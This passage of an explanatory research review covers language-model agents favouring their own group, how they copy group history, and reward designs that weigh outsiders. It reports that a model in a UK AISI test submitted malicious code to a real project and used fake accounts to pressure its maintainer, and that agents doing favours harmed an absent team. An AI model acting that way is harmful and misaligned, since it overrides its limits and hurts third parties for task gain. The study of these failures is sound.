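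History mattered more than group labels when giving required a sacrifice. The history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and reached about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. It generally grew as the agents played more rounds. It also extended to strangers. When GPT-4.1 mini chose between two newcomers who had group labels but had never played with anyone, its history added 3.49 points of favouritism.

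A larger history effect doesn't always mean that outsiders receive less, because most models also became more generous after playing together. They kept at most 2.8 of their ten points, compared with 3.4 to 8.7 with no history. For example, if an agent first gives four points to an insider and two to an outsider, then later gives seven and three, its favouritism doubles from two points to four, but the outsider gains a point. Other models (most of the GPT-5 models and both o-series models) gave outsiders nothing after a history in which each group favoured itself.

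For some models, the size of the effect depended on the wording. Rewriting the costly task in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10. The nine stronger OpenAI models that showed the effect did so under all four wordings that Chen tried.

### Agents copy what their group does

Agents might favour their group because they have become attached to it, or because they are copying what they have seen its members do. To find out which, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. The table shows how much favouritism agents showed after four of the scripts, in the costly task with labels hidden. A negative number means the agent gave more to the outsider.

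| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Groups favour themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

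A fair history removed most or all of the favouritism in every model, and a reversed one made every model favour the other group. Fixed loyalty to insiders can't explain the reversal, but copying can. So can a simple rule of rewarding whoever has been generous, at least for recipients the agent already knew. To separate these two explanations, Chen used the last script, in which the group's behaviour favoured the insider but the two recipients' own records favoured the outsider. Most models followed the individuals' records, while GPT-4.1 mini and three other small models still favoured the insider.

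These scripts also explain why some of the newest models had looked unbiased. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real play, but it favoured insiders by 5.61 points after a script in which each group favoured itself. It had started every real game with an even split, so it was shown only fair behaviour. When Chen showed it only its own part of the biased script, favouritism was 0.23, compared with 4.96 when it was shown only the other agents' part. Sonnet 5.5 also split evenly in real play but followed the biased script. Opus 5.5 barely followed it, though it copied its group when the group was generous to outsiders.

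A model that passes a test with fair partners could therefore behave differently in a group that already discriminates. A developer who tests only copies of Astra together would miss this, because the copies would keep reinforcing each other's fair behavior.

### Does favouring insiders show a wish to harm outsiders?

These tasks can't distinguish a hostile agent from an indifferent one, because the worst an agent can do to an outsider is give it nothing. Even a fairly kind agent would keep its points if it valued the outsider's points slightly less than its own. A tester could separate these motives by adding an option like the costly harm in the three-option test, which lets an agent give up points just to hurt an outsider.

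Lee's simulation allowed unfriendly acts, but the agents didn't criticise or gossip more when they could see the labels. They lost no points for criticising, so this is some evidence against general hostility in those models. But models trained to be polite may avoid open criticism regardless of how they would allocate points.

Chen also tested how agents respond to mistreatment. In one script, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This had no consistent effect on favouritism. GPT-4o's favouritism towards insiders rose by 2.4 points, while GPT-5.1's fell by 2.0. When the agent's own teammates mistreated it, most models kept eight or nine of their ten points and didn't give more to the other group.

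The closest thing to costly punishment in Chen's study was aimed at insiders. When a group member cheated, agents could give up a point to disavow it publicly, and in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 96–100% of agents did. Claude Haiku 4.5 always did so, Sonnet 5.5 did so 12% of the time and Opus 5.5 never did. Agents may disavow a cheater to punish it, but they may also do it to protect their own reputations. They didn't punish the rest of the group for one member's cheating.

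Language models can also harm outsiders when no rival group is involved. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the model was trying to complete its task, which would make this harm for gain, and no team reward is known to have been involved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence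 to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, the model attacked in every replay, although when asked separately it usually said an attack would harm a real person. Adding an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. The model seems to have given the maintainer's interests less weight than the task, but the replays don't show that it would have attacked for no benefit.

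### What about models trained on a shared reward?

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains language models on a shared reward and then measures how they treat a rival group or unfamiliar agents. A narrow search of papers since June 2025 found none, but it could have missed one. Zarov and colleagues' study of a chief executive and its specialists comes fairly close, because every agent received the same credit and the researchers tested for harmful actions. But they had no comparison group trained on individual rewards, so any change could have come from training in general rather than from the shared reward.

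Malenfant studied part of this question by varying how much of an agent's payoff depended on its team's success, without training the models on that payoff. When the share rose from none to all of the payoff, Fable 5's rate of checking for hazards rose by 64.4 percentage points, and the success rate of Nemotron-3 Ultra's teams rose by 28.9 points. Language models can evidently respond to a team payoff they have only read about. The experiment didn't measure what happened to anyone outside the team.

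Rivalry between teams can also increase cooperation. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) put agents into teams for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. When agents both played within their teams and competed against other teams, they cooperated substantially more, including in one-off encounters. However, overall cooperation could rise even if one group were treated worse.

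Agents can also harm an outside team by helping each other. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that did each other favours outside the workflow their designers intended. For some requests, the obvious way to help would damage an absent team's work, but a safe alternative was available. When GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models carried out these favours, they harmed the absent team in 25% to 75.2% of cases. Claude often found safer ways to help and did harm in at most 1.4% of cases.

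The harm in that study resembles choosing the harmful pool in the human experiments, but the agents may not have noticed the safe alternative or realised what their favour would do. Indifference or carelessness would be enough to explain the harm. Claude's results show that the agents could help each other without causing much harm, so cooperation didn't make the damage unavoidable.

Chen's findings suggest one way a shared reward could affect outsiders. A team trained this way might build up a record of members helping each other and ignoring everyone else, much like the script in which each group favoured itself. A new agent that read the record might then copy the pattern, even if its own training had never rewarded that behaviour. Chen changed only what the models read, so the findings do not show whether training would produce the same habit without the record.

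A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same tasks with individual, team or whole-population rewards. Each copy would then meet outsiders it could help, ignore or give up reward to hurt. It would do this once with no record of past behaviour and once with a record of fair behaviour, to separate what the model learned in training from what it copies. Some of the outsiders should be people, or agents that the model believes are people, since Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this belief could hide a bias against other agents.

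## Can outsiders be put into the reward, and what does it cost?

Designers can include outsiders' interests in the reward, and giving those interests a small weight may barely affect how well the team does. They can also protect outsiders indirectly, by rewarding an agent for keeping other people's options open, by changing who belongs to the team during training, or by limiting the losses a team may cause. Whichever method they use, somebody has to decide whose losses count and how much.

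### Charging cars for the delay they cause

Economists call the extra cost that one more driver imposes on everybody else the driver's marginal cost, and they have long proposed road tolls equal to it. Psarou and colleagues built a similar toll into the reward of simulated self-driving cars in Ingolstadt and Provins. Car i learns from

Rᵢ = −eᵢ − β mᵢ

where eᵢ is the car's own travel time and mᵢ is the total delay it causes other vehicles. To find mᵢ, the simulator reruns the day without the car, keeps everyone else's route the same, and adds up how much time the others save. The number β sets the size of the charge. Suppose a car can choose between two routes:

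| Route | Own trip | Total delay to others | Reward at β = 0.1 | Reward at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 300 seconds | 60 seconds | **−306** | −330 |
| Long | 320 seconds | 10 seconds | −321 | **−325** |

β sets the weight on the other drivers' time. The car takes the long route once β is above 0.4. At β = 1, the formula is a difference reward for everyone on the road.

The Ingolstadt simulation had 1,035 vehicles with four routes each. After human drivers had settled into habits, self-driving cars replaced 40% of them and trained for 10,000 simulated days. The table compares travel times after this training with those from the days before the self-driving cars arrived. β was 0.1 for the cars subject to the charge.

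| Self-driving cars that paid the charge | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| All | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |
| The most influential 40% | +1.25% | −3.78% | −0.76% |
| The most influential 10% | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% |
| A random 10% | +1.60% | −3.75% | −0.54% |

On a ten-minute trip, selfish self-driving cars delayed a human driver by about ten seconds, and the charge cut that delay to about six. The self-driving cars also did slightly better, but the difference is too small to mean much with three runs. The charge also helped human drivers in Provins, and at every share of self-driving cars tested.

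Doubling β to 0.2 in Ingolstadt worked less well. Human trips improved by another 0.1 percentage points, but the self-driving cars lost 1.3 points of their own gain, so everyone together saved slightly less time than with selfish cars. This is surprising, because a car with β = 1 ranks its routes by everybody's total travel time, so raising β towards 1 should generally reduce that total. The cars may have learned less well, because the charge adds up small changes in a thousand other trips, and a larger β makes accidental changes a bigger part of the reward.

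The charge also takes a lot of computing, because every car needs its own rerun of every day. For about 414 cars over 10,000 days, that means 4.1 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues therefore looked for the cars whose choice of route most affected total travel time. Charging only the most influential 40% kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and reduced the extra simulations to about 2.5 million, including those needed to identify these cars.

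However, the cars that paid did worse than those that didn't. When the top 40% paid, their trips became 3.3% shorter, while the other self-driving cars' trips became 4.1% shorter. When only the top 10% paid, their trips became 0.18% longer, while the others' became 4.2% shorter. Passengers who learned of this difference would have a reason to choose a car that didn't pay.

The Ingolstadt study compares the charge with selfish cars, so it doesn't show what would happen if a designer added human drivers to a pooled fleet reward. In the earlier study, Psarou and colleagues compared selfish, fleet-wide and system-wide rewards on the road network of Saint-Arnoult as well as on a two-route network. The human drivers' combined travel time in Saint-Arnoult was about 25,640 seconds under all three rewards, and the totals differed by less than five seconds. But only 10 of the 111 vehicles were self-driving,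 and they trained for 300 days, so they may have had too little influence to reveal a difference.

### Protecting people whose goals are unknown

The charge relies on drivers wanting shorter trips. In many other settings, a designer doesn't know what outsiders want. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoided this problem by training a helper to keep another agent's options open. The more situations the other agent can reach, the more likely it is that it can get what it wants.

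Their simplest measure depends on how evenly probability is spread over the other agent's possible next moves. It equals log₂ 4 = 2 when the agent is equally likely to make any of four moves, and 0 when it can make only one. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper trained on this measure did about as well as one trained on the other agent's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the measure protected an agent from its pursuers better than helpers trained on that agent's reward.

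A helper that tries to keep another agent's options open can also stop that agent from reaching its goal. In one maze, the agent's goal was an apple at the end of a narrow corridor. Some helpers that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the entrance, because an agent in a corridor has few places to go. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

The tag game also had outsiders, the pursuers. They wanted to catch the agent, and the helpers got in their way because the pursuers' options didn't count. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem directly in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant into small grids with movable boxes. One kind of assistant learned to increase the user's control over where the user ended up, and another learned to help with the goal the user seemed to have. The table shows the share of 100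 random layouts in which the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant that increased the user's control | Assistant that pursued the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-pursuing assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal, which would make this harm for gain. In another case, the bystander started out trapped behind a box and the assistant left it there out of indifference. This counts as a loss of control only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. The bystander would also have stayed trapped with no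 assistant present, so using that as the baseline would lower the percentages.

Yang and colleagues then gave the bystander's control the same weight as the user's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new reward increased it in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

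### Counting what the agent leaves behind

An agent can also affect people who arrive after it has finished. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds to an agent's reward an estimate of how well others will do in the situation it leaves behind, weighted by a "caring coefficient" w. The paper tests a similar reward with two simulated workers who share the only key to a factory. The first worker can take the key home, return it on the way out, or let the second worker use it first.

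| Weight on the second worker | What the first worker does | First worker | Second worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Takes the key home | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits for the second worker | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first worker loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second worker 90, so returning it is worthwhile when the weight w is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Raising w above 1 only moves the wait from one worker to the other.

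The designer doesn't have to know exactly who will come next, because the agent can average over several guesses about what others want. In another version, the agent gets no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start, so it has a reason to avoid harming them but no reason to improve their position. If an outsider could originally expect 10 points, leaving them with 12 counts as 10, while leaving them with 6 counts as 6.

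*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) has the agent guess another's reward by imagining itself in the other's position and estimating what reward it would get there. This fails when the two have different preferences. For example, a cleaning robot that gains nothing from sleep would estimate that vacuuming at night does no harm.

The extra reward can also lead an agent to put off finishing its task if it is penalized for damage only when it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also warn that a designer could use the same weights to make an agent hurt people on purpose.

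### Changing who belongs to the team

A designer can change the team's membership during training instead of giving outsiders a fixed weight. Baker did this by drawing new reward-sharing weights for every episode. If a stranger belongs to the agent's team in a fraction p of episodes, and the agent can't tell which ones, the stranger's reward has an average weight of p. A raid that raises the team's reward by 1 and lowers the stranger's by 10 then reduces the agent's expected reward if p is above 0.1. If the agent can tell who is on its team, this protection disappears, because the agent can spare its teammates and raid everyone else. It may also be able to tell after release, when strangers are easier to recognise than they were in training.

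In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang and Durugkar (2024) trained agents with changing numbers and kinds of teammates, for situations such as one company's self-driving cars meeting another's. The agents learned to model their teammates' behavior, which raised returns on the shared tasks and helped them work with teammates they had never met. Varying the environment may prepare agents for new partners better than varying the partners does. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), agents trained in many environments worked better with new partners than agents trained with many partners in one environment. Both studies rewarded agents for working with their partners, so the results don't show whether the agents would spare a stranger whose loss didn't count toward their reward.

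### Limiting the damage

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged, measure what happens to outsiders before release, and reject any system that harms them too much. Leibo and colleagues' separate score for background players would be one such measure. For example, if Ingolstadt allowed self-driving cars to lengthen human trips by at most 1.5%, it would reject the selfish cars and admit the ones that all paid the charge.

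The limit can be part of training as well. Constrained reinforcement learning raises the team's return as far as possible while keeping the expected cost below a limit. A common method trains the agents on

team return − λ × outsiders' loss

and raises λ when the loss is above the limit or lowers it when the loss is below. The designer then chooses a tolerable loss, and training finds the weight that achieves it.

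A limit on the average loss can still allow serious harm. Suppose the limit is 2 points per game, and an outsider loses 10 points in a raid. The team can raid in one game out of five, and the same outsider could be the victim every time. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that individual violations remain possible under such constraints, and describes "shields" that block unsafe actions at every step instead. Someone has to specify in advance which actions a shield should treat as unsafe.

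Agents may also exceed the limit despite training. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes a method that trains agents partly on imagined experience. When they exceed the limit, the cause could be a poor prediction of the cost or a badly adjusted λ. The method's test tasks limit the speed of a simulated robot, which is much easier to measure than a loss to a person.

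After an agent is released, the law can make whoever is responsible for it pay for the harm it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, for example, that an agent placing orders can affect a rival's revenue or the safety of workers who never agreed to its use. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artefacts it examined, but the people affected rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did.

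### How much weight is enough?

The weight an outsider needs depends on how much the agent's side loses by sparing or helping them. The table compares five choices from this section and earlier ones.

| Choice | Cost to the agent's side | Benefit to the outsider | Worthwhile when w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning the key | 1 | 90 | 0.011 |
| Giving up the costly raid | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Making room for a merging driver | 8 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.27 |
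| Cooperating in Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Building a garden fence | at least 50 | 20 | 2.5 |

The fence comes from another example by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. A garden owner loses 20 points whenever someone takes a shortcut through the garden. With w = 1, the agent walks around it. With w = 10, the agent also gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps out a third person, who then has to walk further too.

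A weight of 0.2 would prevent the first two harms and wouldn't lead an agent to keep cooperating with a habitual defector for the defector's sake. This would reduce the risk of exploitation that Melting Pot's shared-reward agents faced because they gave strangers the same weight as themselves. But an agent with this weight would leave the driver stuck on the ramp. A designer who wants agents to make sacrifices to help others has to accept a greater risk that others will exploit them.

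Most of the experiments in this section couldn't have revealed such exploitation, because the human drivers in Ingolstadt, the second worker at the factory, and Yang and colleagues' bystanders all behaved in fixed ways. Real drivers who noticed that self-driving cars always gave way might cut in front of them more often.

The calculations also assume that one point means the same to everybody. If the garden owner had reported a loss of 200 instead of 20, a weight of 0.25 would have been enough to justify the fence, so people have a reason to exaggerate. An extreme case is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from everything it receives that maximising a simple sum would give it almost everything. It appears in slides on AI and human preferences published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). The slides also include the economist John Harsanyi's result that,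 if people share the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't benefit one person without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of their interests. This supports using a weighted sum but doesn't determine which weights to choose.

Adding people to the sum also makes credit harder to assign. The reruns in Ingolstadt deal with this, but nobody can rerun a day in a real city, so the cars would have to learn in a simulator or rely on estimates.

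### Should an agent favour its users?

A strong argument for favouring users is that few people would want an agent that didn't. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports on a talk in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a household robot that abandons its family to help poor people in Sudan. This might be the best choice if everyone counted equally, but no family would buy the robot.

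Some jobs also require taking a side. Suppose an agent is selling its user's car. Every extra pound for the seller costs the buyer a pound, so an agent that gave both the same weight would have no reason to ask for a higher price. Counting outsiders in the reward could also be used to excuse disloyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses a shopping agent whose operator has told it to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. The user gets the item within budget but loses some of the benefit a loyal agent would have provided.

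AI companies have adopted versions of this favouritism for their language models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others whose interests it should still consider. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. OpenAI aims to help developers and users while preventing serious harm to them "or others", which limits the harm to outsiders but doesn't give their interests a general weight. These are statements of intent, and a model can fall short of them, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked a software maintainer.

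The argument for including outsiders in the summed reward starts with people who are harmed without having agreed to it. In the same talk, Russell described a robot that delays a flight, taking an evening from a planeload of passengers, so that its owner can keep a dinner plan.

Users may also want rewards that count more people once they consider everyone else's agents. Suppose ten people each own an agent that can gain its owner 1 point by making one of the other nine lose 10. If all ten agents do this and the harm is spread evenly, each person ends up 9 points worse off. All ten would be better off if every agent refused, but each owner would do better still if only their own agent did it. A rule that applied to all the agents would solve this, but competition for customers might not.

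It is probably best to give outsiders a smaller weight than users and to set a firm limit on serious harm. The small weight would prevent damage that agents can avoid with little loss to their users, as it did in Ingolstadt, and would still let an agent bargain for its user. The limit would cover cases where the user gains enough to outweigh serious harm to outsiders at that small weight.

This still leaves the question of who chooses the numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists the open problems most relevant to moral philosophy and social science, and one is how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people. On public roads, a city could set the charge for delaying others, much as it sets tolls. Yang and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for one manager. No such authority exists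 there, so the assistant's developer will choose how much the other employees count, and the developer has a commercial reason to put the paying customer first.
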